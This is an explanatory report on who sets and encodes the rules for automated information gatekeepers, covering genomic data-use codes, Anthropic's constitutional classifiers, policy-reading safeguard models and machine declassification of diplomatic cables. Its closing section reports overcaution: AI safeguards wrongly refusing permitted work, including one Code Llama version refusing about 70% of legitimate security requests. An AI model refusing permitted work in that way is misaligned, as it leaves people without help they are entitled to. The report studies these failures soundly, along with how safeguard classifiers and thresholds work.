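# Who Sets the Rules for a Shared AI Gatekeeper of Information

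## What is a shared AI gatekeeper, and what does it decide?

A shared AI gatekeeper is an automated system that applies one set of rules to grant or refuse requests for information from many people and organisations. The information may sit in a database, such as a hospital's patient records, or it may be something that a capable AI model could tell the person who asks. In the second case there is no file to restrict access to, so the gatekeeper has to control what the model answers.

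No complete example of a shared AI gatekeeper exists. Parts of one are used in systems that check requests for genomic data, in biosecurity screening, in a gateway for data about internet domain owners, and in the safeguards AI companies put around their models. The general public has not agreed on the rules for any of these.

### Who is involved

Every request has a requester and a holder. The requester is the person, organisation or software agent that asks, and the holder is whoever possesses the information or runs the model that could supply it. An access rule states in words who may learn what, for which purpose and on which conditions. An encoded rule is an access rule put into a form the machine can use, which may be a set of codes, a trained model or a text that a model reads. The rule-setter is whoever has the power to write and change the access rules, and may be the holder, a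 regulator, a group of holders or some wider public.

Two more groups have a stake in the exchange but take no part in it: the people the information is about and the people its misuse could harm. For patient records, these are largely the same people. A microbiology technique, however, is not about any particular person, but its misuse could harm anyone.

### One request from start to finish

Electricity meters are a harmless example. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe how detailed readings from smart meters could reduce carbon emissions and save consumers money. The same readings could show when anyone is at home, and even which television channel is on. Suppose an energy company holds such readings, and a university researcher asks for a year of them from 2,000 homes to study how households might shift their electricity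 use away from the evening peak.

The gatekeeper first establishes who is asking, for example by checking a university login or a signed credential. If a software agent sends the request, the gatekeeper has to find out whom the agent acts for. Next it classifies the information. Readings tied to addresses belong in a more sensitive category than an average for the whole town. The company may have labelled its data in advance. If not, a classifier (a model trained to sort requests or answers into categories such as allowed and not allowed) categorises the information when the request arrives. When an AI model would generate the answer, there is nothing to label in advance, so the classifier has to assess the question, the draft answer or both.

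Next, the gatekeeper compares the researcher's stated aim with the purposes that the access rule permits. Anyone can invent an aim, so this check is only as reliable as the evidence for the aim, such as an ethics committee's approval.

The gatekeeper can grant the request, refuse it, give a partial answer, or refer the case to a human. A partial answer might be half-hourly totals for each street, which don't reveal any one home's data. Referral makes sense where the rule is unclear or a mistake would be serious. The gatekeeper then records the request, the rule it applied and the outcome.

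Without that record, nobody could find the gatekeeper's mistakes later. It makes a wrongful refusal when it denies a request that the access rule allows, and a wrongful release when it grants one that the rule does not allow. Both definitions take the rule as given, so a gatekeeper that correctly applies a bad rule makes neither mistake.

### Why anyone would want one

The main reason is that nobody can take information back once someone else has a copy. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem, in which the recipient gains control over any further use and legal or social sanctions come only afterwards. A holder who wrongly refused the researcher can still send the readings next week, but can do very little after wrongly releasing them.

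The check therefore has to come before the release, and human checking takes time. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, describes a related difficulty with public inquiries, which can be reasonably thorough but are expensive and slow.

A machine could also, in principle, read confidential files in full, disclose only what the rules allow and retain nothing, whereas a human reviewer would still know what the files said. Trask and colleagues mention the bomb-sniffing dog as an old, low-technology version of this. Its handler learns that a bag is safe and nothing else about what is in it.

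### Information that can do harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread, or potential spread, of true information. The harm can be trivial. Bostrom's father sometimes missed an important football match because of work and avoided the news until he could watch it later, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen it live, would drop hints that let him guess the winner.

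Dual-use information can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The meter readings are a mild example, since the researcher can use them to save energy and a burglar could use them to learn when a house is empty. The readings are the same in both cases, so a gatekeeper that examined only the information could not treat the two requesters differently.

Bostrom's typology also suggests why access rules are hard to draft. It distinguishes data hazards, such as a detailed blueprint, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a suitably prepared person. A rule that covers only files and figures will miss idea hazards. Drawing attention to a potent idea can add to the risk even when the idea is already public. Clumsy suppression can also backfire, as when the memoir *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A gatekeeper's refusal could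 backfire in the same way, because the requester may infer that there is something worth finding. Bostrom catalogues these harms without weighing them against the benefits of information, so the typology alone cannot justify any particular refusal.

### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues offer a general vocabulary for describing such systems. They say a system has structured transparency to the extent that it follows standards, set in advance, for who may learn which facts, when, and for what purpose. They divide the task into five components and illustrate each with the example of a mailed letter.

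- Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it. The envelope does this for the postal service.
- Output privacy prevents the recipient from working backwards from a result to the information behind it. The writer of a letter achieves it by leaving sensitive details out.
- Input verification lets the recipient check that the information comes from a trusted source, as a signature does.
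- Output verification lets someone check the processing itself. On a letter, an intact wax seal is evidence that nobody tampered with it on the way.
- Flow governance is in place when every party with a legitimate concern about the use of the information has a guarantee that the system will preserve the intended use.

Cryptographers and statisticians have built a range of tools for the first four. Differential privacy, for example, strictly limits the chance that someone could reconstruct an individual's data from a published statistic.

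Flow governance is the part of an information system that determines who may change its rules and assures those with a stake that everyone will follow them. Trask and colleagues observe that even when the other four components work well, the question of which authority can modify the flow remains open. Suppose the energy company promises its customers that researchers will only ever receive street totals. If the company alone can rewrite that rule, customers can rely on the promise only until the company changes its policy.

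The law has long had devices for this, such as escrow and the executorship of a will. A safety-deposit box that needs several keys is a physical one. The 2020 paper's digital counterpart is secure multi-party computation, a family of methods that let several parties jointly compute a result while each keeps its own data hidden from the rest. Here it would divide control over the information among chosen parties, who would have to cooperate before anything was released. For smart meters, Trask and colleagues suggest giving a share of control to bodies unlikely to collude against the customer, such as environmental or privacy organisations. For research data, they suggest funding bodies and groups that protect vulnerable populations. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI models,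 so that outside researchers could examine an especially sensitive model only if several parties approved.

All of this makes an agreed division of control hard to break, but it doesn't help anyone agree on the division. Somebody has to choose who receives a key and how many keys it takes to change a rule, and whoever chooses is the rule-setter in the fullest sense. The letter analogy rather obscures this. It represents flow governance as a letter in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows, which determines who can read the letter but not who may change the lock.

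### Bundling, and who watches the watchers

Besides the copy problem, Trask and colleagues identify two others that make it hard to control information precisely. The first is the bundling problem. A driver's licence proves to a barman that a customer is old enough to drink, but it also shows the customer's name and address, and a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. The street totals in the meter example are an attempt at unbundling. Bluemke and colleagues add an edit problem, where a holder can alter information before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell.

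A trusted third party could solve much of this by reading everything and passing on only what is needed. But this creates the recursive oversight problem, because the third party knows even more than the others, could misuse the information, and needs oversight itself. A shared AI gatekeeper is such a third party, and it has access to more information as more holders rely on it. Bostrom raises a version of this worry that applies even when a system works exactly as its designers intended. A trustworthy government may run a database that later passes to an untrustworthy government.

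Trask and colleagues think technology can ease the problem. An auditor could run specified tests on encrypted records, for example to look for signs of fraud, and learn only the results. In 2020 they wrote that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed to use such methods widely, and Bluemke and colleagues repeated this in 2023. By then, though, a joint project of Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand planned to let civil society researchers audit the two companies' recommender systems through software of this type.

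### What the framework leaves aside

Trask and colleagues distinguish ends (which flows of information are desirable) from means (how to enforce them), and address only means. They write that communities with different values will tend to give very different answers about ends. Near the end of the paper, they return to this question and ask of any ideal flow, "ideal for whom?" The people with the power to design a system may have very different ideals from its average user.

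Their one substantial guide to which goals to pursue is contextual integrity, a framework developed by Helen Nissenbaum and others. It holds that people care more about whether information flows appropriately for its setting than about simply restricting it. For example, a patient tells a doctor things that nearly everyone involved knows the doctor should not tell the patient's employer. The framework works best where such norms already exist. A shared gatekeeper would serve requesters from many settings at once, and some of those settings may have no settled norm to encode, such as when a stranger asks an AI model about laboratory methods. Somebody would have to write the missing norms, and contextual integrity does not specify who should do so.

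### Proposals for building one

Eric Drexler, who suggested the name "structured transparency" to Trask and colleagues, lists a set of possible controls in *Security without Dystopia* (2024). Query filtering blocks questions outside a permitted scope, and redaction removes identifying details. Rate limits cap the number of queries each investigator can make, which Drexler argues can block mass surveillance. Time windows can open recent records and seal old ones, or the reverse. Permissions can be revoked, and the most sensitive actions require keys from several parties.

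Drexler's worked example is detecting plots such as hijackings. AI systems inside a secure boundary would search rich sources of data but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators would then ask a limited number of questions about the case, and substantial evidence would let them learn more, much as a subpoena does.

Drexler cites Cold War arms control as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect missile sites under limits on the frequency and nature of inspections. The comparison is weaker for a domestic system, because the two governments negotiated limits that applied to both, while the people whose data the system searched would have no comparable say in setting the query budget. Drexler has not tested the design, and names complexity, reliability and trust as challenges that grow with scale.

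In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) at Google and Google DeepMind argue that a capable AI model could itself serve as the trusted third party. The parties would agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data safely, and the business wants to protect its secrets. The model examines the code and the database and can output only "yes" or "no". It must retain nothing between uses, and both sides must be able to verify that the agreed model and prompt are the ones running.

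Unlike cryptography, an AI gatekeeper can work from a question written in ordinary language. Its guarantee is weaker, though, because nobody can prove mathematically that a model has correctly applied an imprecise sentence. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to check whether colourings of a thousand random graphs obeyed a simple rule. When the model approved a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. A gatekeeper with that record would wrongly refuse most legitimate requests. The model is several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems, and even then the researchers noticed that it did better at writing code to perform the check.

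Better models will not solve two other difficulties. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established standard for who should run such a system. The scheme also requires all the parties to agree, which is plausible for one regulator and one firm but much less so for millions of requesters.

Forethought's sketches apply a similar system to public institutions. The holder is a government department, and the requester is an oversight body acting on behalf of citizens. In the modest version, AI systems help existing overseers go through internal records and flag irregularities for human review. In the ambitious version, institutions routinely deposit their operational data in a sealed environment that no human can fully access. AI systems there compare the records with the institution's public statements and release their findings but not the underlying data. Forethought cites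 the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, as motivation.

Forethought thinks current technology could perform the core function fairly reliably. An institution that doctored the data it deposited would be much harder to catch, and a false alarm could defame innocent people. Continuous access to the data would probably require new legislation, which the institutions concerned may resist. Forethought therefore suggests starting with voluntary pilots at oversight bodies that already have access to the records.

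## How is an agreed rule turned into something a machine can apply?

People agree on access rules in words, and someone must then encode them in a form a machine can use. There are currently three main ways to do this. A holder can translate the rule into formal codes, use it to train a classifier, or give the text to an AI model that reads it whenever a request arrives.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital holds genetic data from several thousand patients, who all signed a consent form allowing "non-commercial diabetes research". It receives requests for the data from a university group that studies diabetes, a company that studies diabetes, and a university group that studies obesity, which raises the risk of type 2 diabetes.

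### Translating the rule into codes

In genomics, a data access committee usually checks each request for sensitive data against what the participants consented to. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) describes these reviews as slow and sometimes inconsistent, partly because consent forms use vague language. Some committees have read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others have read it as excluding commercial purposes, whatever type of organisation is asking. Terra's *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS*, a post promoting software for such committees, adds that members who are unsure of the terms tend to share too little because they worry about liability.

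The Data Use Ontology (DUO) is a standard vocabulary meant to replace this vague language. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that sets standards for sharing genomic data, approved it in 2019. In June 2021, DUO had 25 terms of two types. Permissions state what a dataset may be used for, such as general research, health research or research on a specific disease. Modifiers add conditions, such as non-commercial use only.

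The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to apply these codes. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, explain how it works:

1. Whoever registers a dataset tags it with the DUO terms that fit its consent form.
2. A researcher who wants the data tags the request with DUO terms that describe the study.
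3. An algorithm checks whether the request falls within the permissions of the dataset.
4. The algorithm suggests a decision to the data access committee, which makes the real one.

The check in step 3 relies on DUO's hierarchy, which places disease-specific research under health research, and health research under general research. A request matches a dataset that carries the same term or a broader one. A melanoma study can therefore use data that participants released for general research, but a general study cannot use data that they released only for melanoma research.

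The hospital would tag its diabetes data with the term for disease-specific research, add "diabetes" from a separate ontology of diseases, and pick a modifier. The university diabetes group would tag its request the same way, and the request would pass.

Whether the company's request is approved depends on the modifier. Workshop slides from the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, CIRM (2022), list one code for non-commercial use, one for not-for-profit use, and one that combines them. The not-for-profit code would exclude the company whatever it planned to do, because it restricts the type of organisation. The non-commercial code restricts the type of use, so the company might pass if it only wanted to do basic research and publish the results. The hospital employee who tags the dataset therefore decides the company's request, possibly years before the company makes it.

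The obesity group's request would probably fail. If disease terms match the way DUO's own terms do, a request tagged "obesity" doesn't fit a dataset tagged "diabetes", because obesity is not a type of diabetes. A human committee might still approve a study of how obesity leads to diabetes. If the group tagged the same study as diabetes research, the algorithm would suggest approval, because it compares tags and cannot check whether they are accurate.

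This is one reason to keep a committee involved. NHGRI, the genomics institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), calls DUOS semi-automated and reports that four NIH committees have tested it.

### Who maintains the codes

A GA4GH working group maintains DUO. Anyone can propose a new term on a public web page, but the proposal needs a specific use case that would help data sharing. The group's leaders discuss it with projects that already use DUO. If they approve the change, the public has two weeks to comment. Patients can take part in the discussion like anyone else, but they have no formal role in the decision under the procedure Lawson and colleagues describe.

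The group deliberately keeps the vocabulary small because it thinks that trying to cover every possible condition would make DUO endlessly complicated. Some people with rare diseases feared that 25 terms could not represent their conditions. The DUO team replied that broader permissions, such as health research, already allow work on rare diseases, and representatives of one rare disease community, RARE-X, later became supporters. The reply works for patients who are happy to give a broad permission, but not for someone who wants to attach an unusual condition that DUO has no term for.

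In one evaluation, DUO could represent about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets studied. Lawson and colleagues also report that holders had tagged more than 200,000 datasets by February 2021. Almost all of these came from a Japanese biobank network that counts each sample as a dataset. The other holders in their table had tagged only about 2,500 in total.

### Training a classifier from a written list

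Codes work when someone can tag the information in advance. For answers that an AI model has not written yet, AI companies often use classifiers instead.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a method that the AI company Anthropic developed to stop its models from giving out information about weapons. It starts with a "constitution", here a list of permitted and restricted types of content in ordinary language. In the example for chemical weapons, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content includes methods for purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of a constitution that permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

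A language model then writes many questions and answers for each item on the list. The researchers have these translated and rephrased to add variety, add harmless questions from contractors, and train classifiers on all the examples. Sharma and colleagues consider the permitted list essential, because without it the classifiers would refuse too many harmless requests.

One classifier checks the question and another checks the answer while the model is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates

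p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system stops the answer. The training procedure penalises wrong estimates at every token, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer before it is complete.

The threshold matters as much as the list. Lowering the threshold causes more wrongful refusals, and raising it causes more wrongful releases. Two companies could adopt the same constitution, choose different thresholds, and give different answers to the same question. The constitution doesn't specify a threshold, so people who agreed only on the text have not agreed on this part of the rule.

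Anthropic's 2026 system adds another step between the written rules and the decision. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first check that runs on all traffic with little computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first check is a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the main model computes internally while it processes text. The second classifier looks at the question and answer together, and the system combines its result with the probe's. This adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. But nobody could work out from the probe's numerical weights which line of the constitution an answer had broken.

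Developers can also write more of the boundary between harmful and legitimate content into the text of the rule. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a publicly downloadable classifier, describes a constitution that the developers fix before generating any examples. Each entry covers the harmful behaviour and the legitimate contexts close to it, such as journalism or support for victims. The developers use these entries to generate harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent.

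A hospital that used this method for its diabetes data would list the types of request to permit and to refuse, then generate examples of each. The university diabetes group would very likely pass. The company's result would depend on the examples. If every company in the examples wanted to develop a drug for sale, the classifier might learn to refuse companies in general, including one that planned to publish everything.

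The training examples might not include obesity. The classifier would still score the request by how closely it resembled those examples, and the score could fall on either side of the threshold. The hospital could then end up with a policy on obesity research that nobody had chosen, whereas with DUO codes somebody at least decided that the data were for diabetes alone.

### Giving the policy to a model

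A third type of system doesn't need new training examples for each rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two models that take a written policy and a piece of content, classify the content under that policy, and give their reasoning. OpenAI says a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from examples that people have labelled. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can change the policy by editing the text.

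LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* provides a template for such policies, with definitions of key terms followed by lists of what violates the policy and what doesn't. The hospital's rule might look like this:

- Diabetes research means a study whose main question concerns the causes, effects, prevention or treatment of diabetes.
- A study is non-commercial if the requester will publish the results and has no plans to sell a product based on them.
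- Grant requests for non-commercial diabetes research and refuse all others.
- If the application does not contain enough information to decide, refer it to the data access committee.

The university diabetes group would pass again. The company would pass if its application described basic research for publication, because the definition concerns the study and not the organisation. The model would have to identify the main question of the obesity group's study. A study of how weight loss affects blood sugar in people with diabetes would probably qualify, and one on obesity and joint pain would not. A model can take these details into account, but an algorithm that compares tags doesn't receive them.

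OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which also takes more time and computing power because it reads a policy for every item. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to choose which content its internal version, Safety Reasoner, checks. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. Sharma and colleagues also tried models with written instructions before choosing trained classifiers, which are cheaper to run and let developers correct weaknesses more systematically.

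The model's reasoning can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it doesn't prove that the model followed the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model gives its reasoning separately from its answer so that people can audit decisions. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. It also reports that when several policies applied at once, the best model got every label right for only about half of the test items.

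More recent work tries to leave the model less to decide. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate document for each category of content, which a model reads in full for every conversation. The document on harassment is more than 300 lines long. Each rule clarifies a borderline case that would otherwise be unclear. The same document also provides the instructions for human labellers, the explanation for customers and a set of tests.

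### How the methods compare

The table shows what would happen to the requests for the diabetes data.

| Request | DUO codes | Trained classifier | Model that reads the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group, diabetes | Grant | Grant | Grant |
| Company, diabetes | Depends on the modifier the hospital chose | Depends on the companies in the training examples | Depends on the definition of "non-commercial" |
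| University group, obesity | Refuse, unless the group tags its study as diabetes research | Hard to predict | Depends on the main question of the study |

Codes are the most predictable. The same tags always give the same result, and a requester who knows the tags can work out the answer before applying. The meaning of a DUO term is also permanent, and Mélanie Courtot, one of the developers, says in GA4GH's *Webinar recap* that this gives users confidence. A trained classifier gives the same score to the same text, but a requester can't easily tell how a small change in wording would affect the score. A model that reads a policy has a similar weakness, although detailed definitions should reduce it.

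Codes are slow to amend because their meanings are permanent. The working group can add a term, but holders then have to find the datasets it applies to and tag them again. This may be an advantage for consent, because the patients agreed to particular terms and might object if those changed. To change a classifier, developers have to revise the list, generate new examples and retrain. A written policy can change between one request and the next. OpenAI says it often launches products with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

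A quick way to amend rules is useful when a new danger appears, but it also makes it easier to change a rule without anyone noticing. A public record of each version would help people notice changes.

GA4GH publishes the DUO vocabulary as a file with numbered releases, so an outsider can look up the terms that applied on a given date. The DUOS code is open source. Sharma and colleagues included the constitutions for the 2025 classifiers in an appendix to their paper but left out some details of the method for security reasons. An outsider who has read a constitution still doesn't know the classifier's threshold or how the classifier handles cases that the constitution doesn't mention.

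A policy-reading model applies the written policy itself as the rule, so outsiders would learn a great deal if the policy were published. They would still need the model to find out how it interprets unclear words. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, so if a holder used it and published its policy, a requester could test an application before sending it. The same openness would help people disguise harmful requests, which is a reason to publish less when the information is dangerous.

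### Rules, standards and unclear cases

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour is a rule because it settles in advance what drivers may do. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court has to decide afterwards what was reasonable. Louis Kaplow argued in his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. Rules therefore make more sense when the same situation comes up often.

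In this sense, the access rules in this report can be either rules or standards. "Tagged for diabetes research" works as a rule. "Diabetes and related conditions" is closer to a standard, and Lawson and colleagues mention that committees interpret this kind of phrase differently.

AI models change Kaplow's calculation because they greatly reduce the work of applying standards. A rule-setter could write "grant requests with a legitimate scientific purpose" and let a model apply it a million times, but this leaves most of the policy to the model. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. Its interpretation of "legitimate" would therefore probably depend in part on the views of those experts, whom the rule-setter may never have met or agreed with.

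More careful drafting helps, but it can't settle every case in advance. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. General words have clear cases and cases where people can reasonably disagree, a feature of language Hart called open texture. Lawmakers can't eliminate the disputed cases because they can't foresee them all. When one arises, someone has to decide whether the rule applies, usually by considering its purpose.

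"Diabetes research" has open texture too. A trial of a new type of insulin is in the term's core, and the obesity study is in its outer area. The hospital could add a sentence about obesity, but the next request might be about sleep, diet or heart disease. DUO's codes don't solve this, because people still have to decide the unclear cases when they tag the dataset and the request. The algorithm works only from those tags.

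Many committee members doubt that software can handle these cases. Everyone interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* rejected full automation of access decisions. They thought sensitive cases required understanding the ethical, legal and cultural context of the data, and one said their committee includes community members partly for this reason. Committee members have an interest in keeping their role, and their view doesn't show that they handle hard cases consistently. Still, resolving an unclear case requires deciding what the rule is for, and there are good reasons to want someone with authority over the rule to make that decision.

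Rahimzadeh and colleagues suggest that software handle the parts of a review that have yes-or-no answers, while committees concentrate on requests that are hard to code, come from people without an institution, or could harm a community. This works only if the system can recognise hard cases. A classifier could send scores near the threshold to a person, and a written policy can instruct the model when to refer a request, as the hospital's does. Either method can miss an unusual case, because a system can be wrong with high confidence. DUOS avoids this problem by sending all its suggestions to a committee, but that gives up some of the time it could save.

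### Who should approve the translation?

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in "Technological Due Process" (2008) that programmers often change a policy, usually unintentionally, when they translate it into code. Written policies contain exceptions and vague terms, but code needs exact instructions, so programmers add their own assumptions or simplify the policy. One of Citron's main examples was a public benefits system in Colorado. Programmers had encoded hundreds of rules incorrectly, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

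Citron saw a legal problem as well as a technical one. US government agencies generally have to announce a new rule and let the public comment on it. If a programmer changes the rule in the code, the agency has in effect made a new policy without doing either. Citron recommended that agencies test their systems, make the code public, and avoid automating decisions that depend on standards.

The argument applies to all three methods, though the translators differ. With DUO, they are the people who choose the tags. With a trained classifier, they include the developers who choose the threshold and the language model that writes the examples. A policy-reading model removes most of the translation, but its interpretation of an unclear word can change a policy just as much as a programmer's assumption can. Citron's advice to leave standards to humans applies less easily to these models, because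 they can at least try to apply a standard, but her point about authority doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

Plans to use DUO at the NIH show how translating a rule can change it. A grant description on the procurement site HigherGov proposes adjusting DUO, the NIH's own limits on the use of its data, or both, so that they match. Changing the limits might only replace an old phrase with a clearer one, or it could widen or narrow what researchers may do with the data. Someone would have to compare the new wording with the original consent forms to find out. Under the plan, NIH committees could review the decisions that DUOS proposes. This helps with individual requests, but a committee that sees only the new wording might not notice that it differs from what participants signed.

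Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that translating old consent forms into DUO terms can produce inconsistent results. For new studies, GA4GH offers consent clauses that already correspond to DUO terms. Patients agree to wording that matches the codes, so nobody has to interpret their consent later. This is probably the best way to approve a translation where it is possible, because the people with the most at stake see it first. It can't help with data hospitals have already collected, or with questions to an AI model, where the people who could suffer from a wrong answer never sign anything.

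In those cases, the body with the authority to make the access rule should also approve the encoded version, since that version determines what requesters get. It doesn't need to understand the software in detail. The hospital's committee could decide in advance how it would answer 50 difficult requests, including the ones from the company and the obesity group, and then compare its answers with the machine's. It would also need to approve a classifier's threshold, because tests on clear cases would not show how the threshold affects borderline ones.

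Plain-language policies make it easier to involve people who don't write software. OpenAI consulted outside organisations, including Common Sense Media, on a set of teenage safety policies that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply. They advised on what the policies should cover and how to handle difficult cases.

Approval also sometimes has to be repeated. If the hospital retrains its classifier or replaces the model that reads its policy, some decisions may change even though the policy text hasn't. The committee should then run its 50 requests again before the hospital uses the new version.

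## How often do automated gatekeepers get it wrong?

The best-documented tests of automated gatekeepers compare the machine's decisions with those of human reviewers and usually show agreement of 95% or more. That figure does not separate wrongful refusals from wrongful releases, and it can be high simply because nearly every case has the same right answer.

### Requests for genomic data

Moran Cabili and colleagues published the first test of DUOS, the Broad Institute's system for matching requests to consent terms, in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021). They translated consent terms and research proposals into DUO codes, ran the algorithm, and compared its decisions with those of a human data access committee. According to Rahimzadeh and colleagues, the decisions matched on all 51 requests.

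This is encouraging, but 51 requests is a small sample. An algorithm that disagreed with the committee 5% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of agreeing on all 51. The team had also translated the requests into codes before the test, so it measured the matching and not how well ordinary applicants would tag their own studies.

The NIH then ran a larger pilot, which NHGRI's *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS* describes. Two committees first tried DUOS on requests they had already decided. In the second phase, committees tested it on new requests, which researchers also submitted through the normal process. DUOS matched the fully human review 95% of the time. NHGRI gives only this overall figure, so it isn't clear whether the other 5% would have been wrongful refusals or wrongful releases.

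An algorithm that matches codes can't decide anything about a dataset whose terms have no code. In *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023) translated 93% of 3,575 sets of NIH conditions into the standard's codes. Another 3% fitted only partly. For example, "brain health and disease" is broader than the code for brain disease. Of the 112 that didn't fit at all, 41 named an area of research, such as ageing or smoking, and 40 named a mixed group of disorders. The team plans to automate decisions fully in stages, beginning with data that participants released for general research, because those datasets have the fewest conditions for an algorithm to misapply.

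### Old diplomatic cables

The US State Department has tested machine review on a much larger scale. A presidential order requires agencies to declassify records of permanent historical value after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to keep them secret. Many of the department's records are cables, the official reports that embassies send home. The reviewer decides whether to release or withhold each cable, as a gatekeeper does, though nobody has to request it first.

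The State Department trained a model on its staff's 2020 and 2021 decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. An official told Government Executive (2023) that the model agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time and cut their work by up to 63%. Another official gave a figure of 97% to 99% for the same pilot in FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*. At an event covered by Federal News Network, he said the figure was 97% and that some of the remaining 3% came from problems with the data.

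*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes the department's review of the 1998 cables, the first with the model in regular use. The model scored each cable from 0 to 1, with low scores for cables that resembled those reviewers had released. Cables below 0.10 counted as confident releases and those above 0.90 as confident withholdings, and a person reviewed the rest.

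At first the model made confident decisions on 61% of the cables. After reviewers checked some of its decisions and the team retrained it, that share rose to 92%. Reviewers then did a second check.

| Model's decision | Check | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | First | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| Release | Second | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| Withhold | First | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| Withhold | Second | 405 | 58.1% |

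By this measure, the model was far better at identifying cables the department could release than cables it should withhold. An overall percentage would have hidden this difference. The department eventually released 98% of the 1998 cables, so a program that released every cable would have matched 98% of the final decisions while also releasing every cable the department withheld.

To guard against the weaker half of the model's performance, the department had reviewers read every cable the model marked for withholding or classified with low confidence, but only a random sample of those it marked for release with high confidence. In total, people read about 20% of the cables. The department therefore relied on the model for releases, which nobody can reverse, but not for withholdings, which can be corrected later. That may be reasonable for 25-year-old cables that the law presumes will become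 public, but it would be strange for information about dangerous pathogens.

In the second check, reviewers would have withheld about ten of the 2,037 cables that the machine released. If the same proportion held across 100,000 machine releases, about 500 would contain something a reviewer would want to protect. Some of those objections might be mistaken, but the department could find the cables that should have been withheld only by reading more of them.

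By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department had begun to publish declassified cables on its website and to adapt the method to other files. It says people will always be involved, partly to notice when the topics in the cables change. A model trained on one year's cables may have to review cables the next year about a crisis unlike anything in its training data. The American Historical Association similarly notes that the pilot's algorithm sorts information without understanding it.

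### Refusals by AI models

AI companies often report mistakes as the share of requests a safeguard blocks in ordinary use, where nearly all requests are harmless. When Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's 2025 classifiers on a sample of real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's 2026 system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, refused about 0.05% of real traffic. By this measure, wrongful refusals have become much rarer.

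These averages are less reassuring for a biologist. Most people who use a chatbot want help with emails, homework or code, which a classifier trained to detect weapons information is unlikely to block. The refusals probably fall mainly on people whose work is close to the forbidden subjects. Suppose that one request in 200 concerns advanced biology, and that all the refusals fall on those requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that the system refused 10% of questions about advanced biology. The one-in-200 figure is invented, but the example shows why a company should publish a separate rate for each field.

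Some benchmarks try to measure how often models wrongly refuse by giving them harmless requests that sound dangerous. In *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), Manish Bhatt and colleagues at Meta asked models for help with legitimate security work. Most of the models refused less than 15% of these requests, but one version of Code Llama refused about 70%. Those models are all obsolete now, so the figures are only of historical interest. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions in the test, so an accurate benchmark of borderline requests will give a far higher rate than an accurate measurement of ordinary traffic.

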